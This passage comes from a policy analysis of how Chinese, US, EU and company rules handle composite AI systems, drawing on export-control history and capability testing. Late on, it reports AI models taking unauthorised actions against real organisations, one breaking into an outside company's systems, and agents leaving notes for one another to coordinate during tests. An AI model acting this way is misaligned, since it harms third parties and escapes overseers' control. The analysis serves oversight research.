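China has not necessarily solved the problem of dangerous composites, because the Interim Measures are mainly meant to control content. Article 4 requires services to uphold "Core Socialist Values" and bans content that incites subversion or separatism, promotes terrorism or ethnic hatred, or is violent, obscene or false. It also covers discrimination, intellectual property and privacy. The list of blocked keywords in the filing documents is likewise meant to control content.

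The Guangzhou guide doesn't require disclosure of training compute, or tests of whether a product can plan a cyberattack or help someone make a weapon. A composite system could handle every politically sensitive question correctly and still be very good at breaking into computers. Article 4's list includes endangering national security, so an assessor could treat hacking ability as relevant, but a keyword list is a poor way to detect it.

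Unlike the American laws, the Chinese system has a named provider for each assembled product and, for a full filing, an official who tries the product out. A regulator could test for hacking ability using the same accounts and procedure with different questions. That would be a smaller change than creating a new duty for assemblers, although it would require expertise that checking content does not.

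### Proposals for a national law

China still has no national statute on AI. Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026) reports that an official of the state planning agency promised on 3 November to speed up work on a comprehensive law and to create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI. Such standards could apply to a model before anyone turns it into a service.

Scholars disagree somewhat on where to add duties and where to remove them. Zhi wants the law to separate the responsibilities of developers, providers and users. A group at Zhejiang University published a draft law in September, with 99 articles in eight chapters, according to 红星新闻's *浙大版人工智能法专家建议稿发布 对话孙笑侠* (2026). Scholars interviewed in Caixin's *浙大版人工智能法建议稿出炉 如何为AI划定法律边界* (2026) say the draft is partly meant to answer companies' complaints about duplicated compliance work and too many procedures before launch. The complaints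 are understandable when a small firm has to file its algorithm and its product separately, but for a composite, those procedures are also the main time an outsider looks at the whole product.

Duties on developers would make the most difference to private use. A company that only trains a model and publishes the weights arguably provides no service, and neither does a firm that downloads them for its own staff. The Interim Measures may therefore impose no duties on either, even if the firm combines the model with several others into a much more capable system.

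## Components and combined products in export control

Export officials have dealt with combined products for much longer than AI regulators. They must decide whether a machine needs a licence when only one of its parts would, and whether a set of parts needs one when no single part would. In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, makes these decisions for most goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. Some of its methods could work for composite AI systems, but its oldest limits on computers failed when buyers learned to link ordinary machines together.

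### Counting US content by value

The US claims authority over many foreign products that contain American parts, but its de minimis rule exempts those with a small share of controlled US content. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Scope of the Export Administration Regulations* sets the limit at 25% of the product's value for most destinations and 10% for a few, such as Iran and North Korea.

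Suppose a German company makes a machine worth $100. If it contains $30 of controlled US content, it exceeds both limits, and the US rules apply. With $20, the machine is exempt if it goes to India but not if it goes to Iran. With $8, it is exempt in both cases.

A part counts as controlled only if it would need a US licence to go to the same destination on its own. If $18 of the $30 in parts can go to India without a licence, the machine's controlled content for India is $12, and the machine is exempt there. The manufacturer does this calculation itself, using market prices, and keeps a record of its method.

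Exceeding the limit brings the whole machine under the US rules. Whether the manufacturer then needs a licence depends on what the machine is, where it is going and who will use it. Below the limit, the whole machine is exempt, including its US parts. The German company could send $20 of US parts to India inside its machine, even though the American supplier would need a licence to send them there separately.

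Some foreign products are subject to US rules no matter how little US content they contain. A product with any US part from certain military or satellite categories is covered if it is going to a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Some chipmaking machines are covered if they contain a single US integrated circuit, although machines from certain countries are excluded. Price is a poor measure of a part's importance in these cases, because a cheap part can be essential to a very sensitive machine.

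### Looking through to a part or its origin

The State Department controls military items under a separate set of rules, the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Under ITAR, a listed part generally stays controlled after a manufacturer builds it into a civilian product. Lawyers call this looking through the product to the part. For example, if an airliner contains one listed military sensor, the exporter needs approval for that sensor even though the rest of the aircraft is civilian.

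Other rules control parts based on their purpose. Many entries on the US control lists include parts "specially designed" for a controlled product. A part usually meets this definition if it was made for such a product, or if its design is what allows the product to reach the controlled level of performance. Exemptions exclude ordinary screws, parts equivalent to those in uncontrolled products, and parts developed for general use. A standard power supply can therefore be exempt even if it is used in a controlled computer.

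The foreign direct product rule can cover a product with no US parts. It applies to certain foreign products made directly from specified US technology or software, or made in a factory whose essential equipment was made using such technology. For example, a chipmaker in Asia that uses US-designed equipment may need a US licence to sell its chips, depending on the type of chip and the customer.

Some newer versions of the rule cover a product if it simply contains a chip from such a factory, so the US can control a foreign chipmaking machine because of how someone else made one of its components.

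### How clusters defeated the limits on computers

From 1991, the US used a measure called composite theoretical performance to decide which computers needed an export licence. It was expressed in MTOPS, or millions of theoretical operations per second. The measure did allow for combinations, because many computers already had several processors. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) reprints the calculation:

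CTP = TP₁ + C₂ × TP₂ + … + Cₙ × TPₙ

TP₁ is the rating of the fastest processor, which counts in full. The rating of each other processor is multiplied by a factor, C, which depends on how the processors are connected. If they share memory, C is 0.75. If they have separate memories and fast links, C is 0.75 for the 2nd to 32nd processors, 0.60 for the 33rd to 64th, 0.45 for the 65th to 256th, and 0.30 for any more.

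A machine with 256 equal processors and fast links would therefore count as 1 + 31 × 0.75 + 32 × 0.60 + 192 × 0.45, or about 130 processors. With links at a tenth of the formula's reference speed, it would count as only about 21, even though the formula applies no reduction for slow links to the first 12 modern processors. But the reference speed was only 20 megabytes per second, so once ordinary links exceeded it, they received the same weight as much faster ones.

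The main weakness was that exporters had to add up the ratings of processors only if they were specially designed to work together or connected by specially designed hardware. A company that sold 256 ordinary computers rated each one separately. The buyer could then link them with ordinary network equipment into a cluster that no exporter had sold.

GAO's *Export Controls* (2000), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, called the system ineffective because people could exceed its performance limits by linking computers together. The limit for countries such as China and Russia had risen to 28,000 MTOPS in August 2000, but people had already built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from readily available parts. Linking the computers added only 10% to 30% to their cost. The necessary software was widely available, and universities around the world taught the programming. An Indian facility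 that the US suspected of links to weapons programmes was advertising its own cluster design.

Clusters weren't a complete substitute for the best machines. According to a Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory analysis cited by GAO, they performed up to about a third as well as the best parallel computers of a similar type. They were also harder to run than to build, because without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule jobs and move data by hand. Limits on single machines might still have worked for problems that couldn't be divided among separate computers. Teams of AI agents showed a similar weakness in Kim and colleagues' planning tests.

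#### The proposed replacements

GAO collected 12 ideas for fixing the controls, and most of them didn't deal with clusters. One of these was to rate a computer by the performance its buyer could reach later. A machine with four processor slots would count as having four processors, even if it was sold with one. This would have stopped buyers from avoiding the limit with cheap upgrades, but they could still have linked several machines after delivery.

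Another idea was to control the network equipment. Officials and manufacturers told GAO that this would be extremely difficult, because the equipment was fairly cheap and made in factories around the world. Controlling software looked no easier, since some cluster software was free on the internet. Livermore's analysis supported raising the limit to whatever performance clusters could reach, then 50,000 to 70,000 MTOPS, so that the limit would at least match what was available.

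The government did raise the limit, and went well beyond that:

| Date | Limit for countries such as China and Russia |
|---|---|
| January 1996 | 2,000 MTOPS for military users, 7,000 for civilian users |
| August 2000 | 28,000 MTOPS |
| Before January 2002 | 85,000 MTOPS |
| January 2002 | 190,000 MTOPS |
| April 2006 | 0.75 weighted teraflops, under a new measure |

By 2002, officials were citing the possibility of combining small computers into clusters as a reason to deregulate large ones. In 2000, the president's reports to Congress had discussed clusters without saying that their performance already exceeded the new limits. GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) describes the later increase in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS. According to IT World Canada's *GAO*, the Bush administration supported that increase partly with evidence that other countries could build clusters as powerful as a supercomputer.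 GAO found the increase inadequately justified.

The Congressional Research Service's *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* counts clusters of ordinary workstations or personal computers as high performance computers. This definition is sensible for policy, but it leaves officials with no transaction to license when a buyer gets the machines one at a time.

#### The 2006 measure

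In 2006, the Bureau of Industry and Security replaced the old measure for computers with adjusted peak performance. This is the sum of the processors' speeds on high-precision arithmetic, with each speed first multiplied by 0.9 for vector processors, which were especially useful for some military work, or by 0.3 for others. A computer with ordinary processors needed a licence above about 2.5 trillion operations per second, while one with vector processors needed a licence above about 0.83 trillion.

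The Bureau gives a score of 0.0384 to a fast processor that it expected manufacturers to be making by the end of 2007. Nineteen of these processors together would have stayed under the new limit of 0.75, and twenty would have exceeded it. The Bureau chose this limit partly because Chinese clusters made of ordinary parts were already among the world's 500 fastest computers. It wanted to concentrate on vector machines and specialised clusters, which were harder to copy, rather than try to stop ordinary clusters.

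The regulations also kept controls on parts for combining computers. One entry covered circuit assemblies specially designed to raise performance by joining processors, if the combined performance exceeded the limit. Another covered equipment for connecting separate computers at more than 1.25 gigabytes per second, but not ordinary network adapters. Exporters couldn't use a common licence exemption if they knew the buyer would use the product to build something above that exemption's limit.

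These rules covered some combinations before anyone had assembled them, but only if a part had an unusual design or the exporter knew the buyer's plans. The Bureau expected the new measure to cut licence applications for high performance computers by about 90%, a reduction of only six applications over six months. Most of the trade in ordinary computers was already outside the limit by then.

### AI chips since 2022

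The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) introduced limits on exporting advanced chips to China. The limits covered chips that were very fast and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. The second condition made sense because developers train large AI models on thousands of chips at once. But it allowed the chipmaker Nvidia to sell Chinese customers the A800 and H800, fast chips with slower links.

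A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original four-part test with two simpler categories. The new limits use total processing performance and no longer depend on link speed. Total processing performance is trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations per second scores 4,800, enough for the stricter category.

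A chip that scores at least 1,600 can also fall into that category if its performance density, the score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, is 5.92 or more. A chip with a score of 2,000 and an area of 300 mm² has a density of 6.7, so it is in the stricter category. At 500 mm² its density is 4 and it is in the lighter category, and at 700 mm² it is in neither. The density test makes it harder to replace one large chip with several small, efficient ones.

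A computer that contains one chip from the stricter category is also controlled because of that chip. Another rule applies to the combined machine, and in China it covers supercomputers with at least 100 petaflops (10^17 operations per second) of high-precision performance in a space of about 1,200 cubic metres or less. A supplier may need a licence for a chip it could otherwise sell freely if it knows the customer will use it in such a machine. This rule addresses the problem of 2000 more directly than a limit on individual computers, but it still relies on suppliers knowing what their customers are building.

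In January 2025, the US government tried to count chips by customer and by country. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) exempted small purchases in most countries outside the strictest group. A customer could receive chips with a combined score of up to 26.9 million a year, or about 5,600 chips that score 4,800 each, and had to certify that it was within the limit. Purchases from all suppliers counted towards the same total, so a customer that reported honestly couldn't avoid the limit by splitting its order.

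Approved data-centre companies would have had a much higher limit in each country, rising from 633 million at the start of 2025 to about 5.1 billion in 2027. The Bureau chose these figures to stay about a year behind the clusters it thought developers would need to train the most advanced models. This combined limit was designed to rise with the technology, but it depended on a forecast that could easily have been wrong.

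### The control on model weights

The same rule added the first US export control on the weights of advanced AI models. It covered closed models trained with at least 10^26 operations, but not open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security worried that anyone who stole a model's weights could copy them and immediately send them anywhere in the world. The rule didn't place new restrictions on customers who used a model through its developer's service.

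The control had its own foreign direct product rule, which treated a model's weights as a product of the advanced chips used to train it. A foreign company that trained a sufficiently large closed model on chips subject to the US rules could need a US licence to send the weights to another country. The rule also covered fine-tuned or compressed versions. It was broader than any of the three state laws, which apply to developers and have no rule about where a model's training chips came from.

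In May 2025, shortly before companies had to comply, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the whole rule and wouldn't enforce it in the meantime. But on 17 August 2026, the regulations published by the Bureau of Industry and Security still contained the provision on foreign-made model weights.

Even if the control had survived, it would have had little effect on the test case. The original version uses open-weight models, and the firm's fine-tuned copy took less than a tenth of the compute needed for the control to apply. In variant B, the closed model is large enough to be controlled, but its weights stay with the developer, so the firm can build a product around the model and sell that product abroad without exporting the weights.

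### Applying these methods to composite AI systems

None of these export rules was written for composite AI systems, but lawmakers could borrow the methods. The results would be very different:

| Method | Original test case | Variant B |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the product's value | Probably exempt, because the general models are free | Depends on prices |
| Looking through to a covered model | Exempt | Covered |
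| Specially designed parts | Perhaps the router | Perhaps the router |
| Origin of the parts | Covered if a part comes from a covered model | Covered |
| Combined performance | Depends on the measure | Covered under most measures |

Counting content by value is the least suitable method. The original test case gets most of its ability from models that are free to download, so they would make up 0% of its value. Even when the firm pays for a model, the price is a poor measure of what the model contributes. Suppose the firm sells variant B for $100 a month per customer and pays $40 of that to the closed model's developer, so the model's share is 40%. If the firm raises its price to $200 and still pays the developer $40, the share falls to 20%, below the usual limit, but the product can do the same things.

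Another problem with the calculation for foreign software is that the software's total value can include a forecast of all future sales. A company that spent $3 million on controlled US code would be within the 25% limit if it could justify a forecast of $12 million. A manufacturer of physical products has to buy another part for every unit it sells, but a software company can copy the same code indefinitely, so the code's share of the total value falls as expected sales rise.

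Looking through a product to the covered model inside it would be simple for variant B. If a product includes a model above the threshold, the firm that assembles the product would have duties too. This might cover thousands of ordinary apps, including ones that use the model only to summarise emails, so lawmakers would probably need to exempt low-risk products. The rule would also not cover the original test case, because no model in it is above the threshold.

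The idea of specially designed parts fits orchestrators best. The small model in *ToolOrchestra* was trained to direct other models, much as some circuit assemblies were designed to join processors. A general model has many uses and would probably be exempt. But a builder who couldn't get a controlled orchestrator might write a simple one or use a general model to direct the others. Officials faced much the same difficulty with network equipment in 2000.

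A rule based on origin would be more useful for distilled and fine-tuned models. It could cover a small model because it learned from a covered one, as the first version of New York's RAISE Act did in some cases. It would still miss separately trained models that are dangerous only when combined. Regulators would also need reliable records of each model's training.

Measures of combined performance come closest to what a rule for composite systems needs, because they apply even when every part is below the limit. They worked acceptably for processors because engineers could describe the parts in the same unit and estimate how much performance was lost when they were joined. But experts at a 1997 meeting found that the MTOPS measure could be wrong by a factor of two, and recommended reviewing any such measure every two years.

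Nobody has a comparable discount for AI models, and adding up their training compute is a poor substitute, so a regulator would probably have to test the whole system. A composite's performance also changes from task to task and whenever someone improves the scaffold, whereas a chip's score stays the same whatever its owner runs on it.

In 2000, foreign buyers usually linked their computers after delivery, where US export officials couldn't see them. AI regulators are better placed when a firm assembles models and sells the result in the EU or California, because they can impose duties on the firm even if they can't control the parts. Someone who downloads open-weight models and combines them privately is much more like the buyers who built clusters.

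## Capability as the trigger

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when tests show that a model or system can do certain things, such as find and exploit flaws in software. Lawmakers who use one don't need a formula for adding up a composite's parts. But somebody has to test the composite, and most capability triggers so far apply to individual models.

Suppose a law applies to any model that solves at least 50 of 100 hacking tasks. The three general models in the test case solve 25, 30 and 38 without tools. The best of them solves 46 when a tester gives it a scaffold and a code-execution tool. The finished product solves 58, because the code-analysis model points the general models towards likely flaws. These figures are invented, but they fit the kind of work where combining models helps most. No single model reaches 50, so the law doesn't apply to the models or the product. More generally,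 people can misuse a combination of models that are each safe alone.

A trigger's effect on composites therefore depends on whether testers examine the model alone, the model in a scaffold or the finished system. It also depends on who tests, when, and whether anyone has to test again when a builder assembles a new system.

### How compute, capability and risk thresholds differ

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives compute, capability and risk thresholds different roles. As in Heim and Koessler's paper, training compute is only a first filter. Capability is a better proxy for risk than compute and is easier to evaluate than risk itself, so it can be the main trigger for extra safety measures.

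A risk threshold sets a limit directly on the likelihood and severity of harm. In US aviation, for example, failures that would prevent a safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight hours. Koessler and colleagues consider this kind of threshold ideal in theory, but they think estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable to be the sole basis for decisions.

Suppose, for example, that a regulator decides no AI product may raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than 0.1 percentage points. Fifty groups attempt such an attack each year, and each has a 0.02% chance of success, so the total chance is about 1%. A product would break the limit if it raised each group's chance to just over 0.022%, and no test could measure such a small change. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds to help set capability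 thresholds, and then rely mainly on those.

A capability trigger that applies only to models above a compute threshold misses the same composites that the threshold misses. If regulators test only models above 10^26 operations, they will never test any part of the original test case, however good the tests are.

In the Seoul commitments of 2024, 16 companies promised to set thresholds for severe risks from "a model or system", a phrase that covers finished composite products. But each company chooses its own thresholds, and the commitments apply only to companies that signed them.

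### SB 1047's equal-performance test

An early draft of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as amended on 16 April, added a performance test to its compute threshold of 10^26 operations. It also covered any model trained with enough compute that one could reasonably expect it to perform at least as well on common benchmarks as a model trained above that threshold in 2024.

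This was a test of expected performance, which made sense because developers had to know before training whether the bill would apply, but that expectation had to be based on the amount of training compute. The draft defined an AI model about as broadly as SB 53 does, so a composite might have counted as one. But a composite that performed well because of its orchestrator or tools wouldn't clearly have met the test, since its training compute alone gave no reason to expect that performance.

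The words "in 2024" fix the standard while training methods improve, so smaller and smaller models could meet it over time. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024) notes that the words had stayed in the bill by mistake and that the bill's author had agreed to remove them, but they still appear in the April text. If the compute needed for a given performance fell by two-thirds each year, 9 × 10^24 operations would be enough to meet the standard after about 2.2 years, and the test case's largest model could have qualified on its own by late 2026. If the comparison were with current models instead, that model would still fall well short.

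#### Testing for hazardous capabilities

The draft dealt better with elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out a model's best performance. Developers of covered models could avoid most duties if they could reasonably rule out a "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help cause $500 million of damage through cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. A capability counted even if it appeared only after outside experts modified the model to demonstrate it, for example by fine-tuning it or adding tools.

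Developers would have done the testing themselves, but in enough detail for others to replicate it. They would also have had to allow a safety margin and, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee, periodically reassess capabilities and safeguards.

None of this clearly applied to a firm that assembled a product. The draft's definition of a developer excluded "an application developer using sourced models", which describes the firm in variant B well. The firm in the original test case also fine-tunes a model, so its position is less certain. But the main duties applied to covered models that weren't derivatives of other models, and a fine-tuned copy is a derivative.

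Lawmakers later replaced the equal-performance test with a requirement that training also cost more than $100 million. The blogger thezvi argued in *SB 1047 Is Weakened* that this change severely weakened the bill. The change removed the only part of the definition that would have covered smaller models as they caught up.

### The US executive order of June 2026

The federal government now has a capability trigger that includes no public compute threshold. President Trump's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, signed on 2 June 2026, directs agencies to create a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities of AI models". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model" after consulting other officials.

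The order doesn't restrict this label to general-purpose models, so the NSA could apply it to a narrow model for finding software flaws. The EU's systemic-risk rules and the three state laws wouldn't cover such a model.

A developer can ask the government whether a model under development qualifies. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", who get early access to help them protect critical infrastructure. The order expressly creates no mandatory licence, so a label alone doesn't oblige anyone to test a product or hold it back.

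Breaking Defense (2026) points out that developers can decline to share a model but can't opt out of the NSA's assessment. It quotes Christopher Koopman of the Abundance Institute, who objects that a company can neither see nor contest the benchmark behind the label.

#### Whether the programme is really voluntary

The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the programme is voluntary in name only. On 12 June, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which ended public access. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it received approval for a broad launch in July.

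The think tank has political reasons to criticise the administration, but its account of the pressure on companies is plausible. A developer that has just seen a rival lose market access will probably hesitate to refuse a request.

This pressure can also affect composites. If variant B had depended on Fable in June, the firm would have lost its strongest component without anyone having tested its product. The original test case would have kept working because the firm holds its own copies of the open-weight models.

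#### What the government has published since August

The order requires the benchmark to be classified. The White House has also kept the voluntary framework for developers secret, although the order doesn't require this. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that an official said the framework was finished on time. The next day, Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would see the details.

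Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from people familiar with the meetings. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and present national security risks. One of Nolan's sources said that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". Companies are reportedly supposed to submit models that are as close to launch as possible, and several officials share the review.

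Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reports that the text expressly states it does not restrict open models after their release. It quotes Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, who calls the framework a way to cooperate before release and says the government is handling restrictions on Chinese models separately.

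Attempts to get the framework's text have produced very little. The legal group Protect Democracy sued on 1 September, as it explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026). The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out nearly everything of interest. In mid-October, Conner (2026) reported in *The Many Open Questions* that the framework was still secret and that nobody outside the process knew which models it covered.

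Other official sources have revealed little more. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the NSA's deputy director wouldn't name the participating companies. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* reports that officials told the Commerce Department's AI testing centre to pause public reports of its model reviews while agencies carried out the order.

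Because of the secrecy, the public doesn't know whether the NSA tests a bare model or gives it tools and a good scaffold, which is the most important question for composites. Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because developers could train their models on them. That reason is much weaker for a general description of the method, such as whether the model can run code during the test or how many attempts it gets.

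#### Model or system

*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, the House Republican Policy Committee's summary of the order, shows how easily officials mix up models and systems. It describes a process for deciding when a "system" qualifies as a covered frontier model, and it cites intelligence guidance that defines frontier models as general-purpose AI systems near the cutting edge.

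If the NSA uses the words this loosely, it might test a composite and label the whole product. But the part of the order that creates the benchmark refers to models throughout, and a party's summary can't change that. The NSA would also need access to the product, or at least the right to test it as an ordinary customer could.

#### Proposed improvements

The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and applies it. It proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the evaluation standards independently, while government agencies keep the final decision. These centres already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers.

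*IAPS Reacts to the White House Executive Order on AI Innovation* (Rosen and O’Brien) collects further criticisms from researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. One is that a benchmark for hacking will miss models that are dangerous in biology or that speed up AI research. This gap probably matters less for composites of smaller models, because they are likely to catch up with frontier models in hacking before they do in other areas.

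Another criticism is that companies may keep their most capable models for internal use. The institute's researchers want the NSA to test such models even if the companies never plan to release them. The same reasoning would apply to a composite that a firm assembles only for its own staff, but an agency would be even less likely to hear about it.

### Testing under the EU Code of Practice

The EU's Code of Practice has much more detailed public rules on testing. Its safety and security chapter sets out what a provider has to test once its model is in the systemic-risk category, and what the provider does next depends partly on the capabilities it finds. The Code doesn't decide which models belong in that category.

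A provider that follows the Code must make a serious effort to elicit the model's capabilities, at least matching what realistic attackers could manage. This can include changing the amount of inference compute, fine-tuning the model, improving the prompts, and adding scaffolds and tools. The tests must also reflect how people are likely to use the model in products, including the tools it will have there. The provider has to consider its own planned products, and known uses of similar models that it can't rule out for its own model.

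These rules therefore require the provider to test the model in a scaffold as well as on its own. The provider must usually also involve independent outside evaluators. After release, it must update its report to the AI Office if there is good reason to think its earlier conclusions no longer hold, for example because the model has gained new tools or people have started building it into very different products.

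The rules work reasonably well for common combinations. If many customers connect a model to a code-execution tool, the model's provider should test it with one. The rules work less well for unusual combinations of several companies' models, because a provider may not know that a combination exists and may be unable to get the other models. Even 40 models, fewer than Microsoft's router can choose from, make 780 possible pairs and 9,880 groups of three, not counting different tools and instructions. Testing the combinations that firms sell would be far more practical.

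### Company frameworks

Many frontier developers have voluntary policies with capability thresholds. Koessler and colleagues give the example of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which links specific model capabilities to specific safety measures.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has a broader trigger than most. Besides frontier models, it covers OpenAI's agentic systems if they substantially advance what AI can do, even if only OpenAI's staff use them. It also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys an existing model. Testers are supposed to use the strongest settings and the best available scaffolds. A new combination of OpenAI's models could therefore require a new assessment even if none of the models had changed.

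The company still decides what counts as a substantial advance or a significant change. OpenAI made a similar judgement when it chose not to rerun its safety evaluations for GPT-5's "pro" setting. A regulator might have reached the same conclusion, but a company has an interest in deciding that it has tested enough.

Anthropic's policy of October 2024 called for a new comprehensive assessment when a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation had accumulated. A time limit like this can prompt a new test after a series of small changes, none of which would justify one by itself. That makes it useful for composites, whose builders may change a tool or an instruction every week.

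### The test case under these triggers

| Trigger | What testers examine | Who tests, and when | Original test case | Variant B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047's April draft | The model, including experts' modifications | Its developer, before and after training | Perhaps the largest model, but not the product | The closed model |
| US order of June 2026 | "AI models", with or without tools | The NSA, with voluntary access before release | Possible in theory, but reportedly outside the framework | The closed model |
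| EU Code of Practice | The model with realistic scaffolds and tools | The model's provider and outside evaluators, before and after release | Nothing | The closed model in typical products |
| OpenAI's 2025 framework | OpenAI's models and some of its agentic systems | OpenAI, before deployment | Nothing | The closed model, if OpenAI made it |

The entries for variant B assume that the closed model's developer takes part in the US programme and follows the EU Code. Under every trigger in the table, someone may examine the closed model, but nobody has to test the firm's finished product. The EU Code comes closest to requiring such a test, because its testers must consider how customers are likely to use the closed model. A large developer would still have little reason to study one customer with $20 million in revenue.

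The US order gives the government the most freedom to examine the original test case. The firm's code-analysis model could qualify for the NSA's label even though it is narrow, and its fine-tuned model could qualify whatever its training compute. But if neither model scored highly enough alone, the NSA could apply the label only by treating the whole product as a model. The firm also sells a closed service built on open-weight models, and it is unclear from the reported terms whether such a product counts as open or closed. Companies that work with open weights told Nolan they didn't know whether they could submit their models.

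A small change in wording would solve part of the problem by applying the trigger to "a model or system, with the tools it has when customers use it". In the invented example, the product would then count as having solved 58 of the 100 tasks, and the law would apply. The change would not address the practical objections, which are more serious for composites than for single models.

### Gains after testing

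A product can become more capable after it has passed a test. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) surveys techniques such as better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning, and estimates how much extra training compute would have given the same improvement. Most of the techniques matched more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and some matched more than a twentyfold increase.

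Those estimates came from older models and particular benchmarks, so they may not apply to today's products. More recent measurements also show large gains, though less consistently. In Kim and colleagues' tests, orchestrated teams of agents scored 28 percentage points higher than single agents in financial analysis, but much lower at planning. In the CTI-REALM tests, a tester who stopped the open-weight models early would have underestimated them.

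A safety margin, which SB 1047's draft required, could account for gains from tools, but a margin large enough for the biggest gains would also cover many harmless products. If duties were meant to apply at a score of 50% and the regulator allowed for an improvement of 28 percentage points, the threshold would have to be 22%. The duties would then apply to the weakest model in the invented example even without tools.

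Repeated testing is a better answer, as long as minor changes don't each require a full evaluation. A builder could run a short set of tests automatically after each update and do a full evaluation if the score rose noticeably. A new model, a new tool that lets the product act, or a large increase in inference compute could also require a full evaluation. The short tests would have to cover the dangerous skills themselves, since Kim and colleagues found that one change can improve performance on some tasks and worsen it on others.

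### Assemblies that nobody reports

A regulator can't test a product it doesn't know about. Large training runs leave records with cloud companies, but a builder can connect three downloaded models on rented computers without doing anything that looks unusual.

This objection is strongest for private use. If a criminal group assembles a composite for itself, a testing rule is unlikely to reach it. The White House order directs the attorney general to prioritise prosecuting people who use any kind of AI to break into computers, but prosecution comes after the attack.

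The objection is much weaker for products on sale. A firm that wants customers has to make itself known, and China's filing system shows that regulators can collect notices from more than a thousand services. A regulator could use short notices to identify products that combine several capable models with tools that let them act, then choose some for testing. The notices would serve the purpose that Koessler and colleagues give to compute, without relying on a measure that misses composites. There would need to be some penalty for failing to file, since the regulator could otherwise miss firms that didn't.

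### Cost, noise and the risks of testing

Capability tests can easily misclassify a product whose capability is near the threshold. Suppose a product can really solve 50% of the relevant tasks and the threshold is 55%. If the test has 40 independent tasks, the product will reach the threshold by luck about 32% of the time. With 400 tasks, this falls to less than 3%, but testing costs roughly ten times as much. The problem is worse for long tasks, because each attempt may take hours and many tests include only a few such tasks.

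Adding more tasks doesn't help if the tester uses a poor scaffold, because the scores will still be consistently too low. A product may pass only because nobody tried hard enough. A low score is therefore weaker evidence of safety than a high score is of danger. Time limits add to this problem. Rosen and O'Brien report a colleague's warning that outside evaluators have struggled to reach firm conclusions in the short time companies give them.

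Realistic testing can also be dangerous. Nolan reports that the UK's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations during cybersecurity tests in July 2026. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and turned off important safeguards. In a separate test, one of Meta's models broke into an outside company's systems after a contractor misconfigured the test environment.

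According to an account that Nolan summarises, agents in an OpenAI test of an unreleased model began leaving notes for one another when they struggled with security tasks, and later divided up the work. This is especially relevant to composites because a tester who ran one agent at a time wouldn't have seen it. Testing many agents together would have given a better picture of what they could do, but would also have required much stronger isolation.

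These difficulties are good reasons not to impose heavy duties after a single result near the threshold. A regulator could respond to such a result by running a larger test instead. The difficulties do little to justify going back to compute alone, because even a precise compute count may give no information about what a composite can do.

### The burden on small builders

Frontier developers have security staff and can spread the cost of testing over many customers. A firm like the one in the test case has neither advantage, and it may change its product more often. If such firms had to commission a full evaluation after every update, many would probably stop combining models or rely entirely on a large developer's product.

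SB 1047's April draft contained a less burdensome procedure that lawmakers could adapt. A developer could claim an exemption if its model would perform worse on all the relevant benchmarks than a model that clearly lacked hazardous capabilities, and had no greater general capability than that model. The developer had to certify this under penalty of perjury. If it made an honest mistake, it could avoid a breach by reporting the mistake within 30 days of finishing training and shutting the model down until the developer complied with the other duties.

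For composites, the comparison would have to use tests of hacking and other dangerous skills. The draft relied on benchmarks of general performance, and the test case might score poorly on those while being unusually good at finding software flaws. With the right tests, a firm selling a harmless office assistant could finish the comparison quickly, and the regulator could concentrate on products with worrying results. A California State Assembly committee later proposed removing the exemption from SB 1047, so the exemption was never tried under the bill.

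Exempting small firms altogether might not please them either. Nolan reports that some open-source developers worry customers will prefer closed models that appear to have government approval. Small firms are also at a disadvantage because the benchmark is secret, which leaves them no public standard to test their products against, while the largest companies at least attended a briefing on the framework.

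## Whether builders combine models because of the rules

Most firms that assemble composites would gain little by avoiding the compute thresholds, because the duties that apply above those thresholds normally fall on whoever trained the model. If the firm in variant B replaced its closed model with several smaller ones, its legal position would hardly change.

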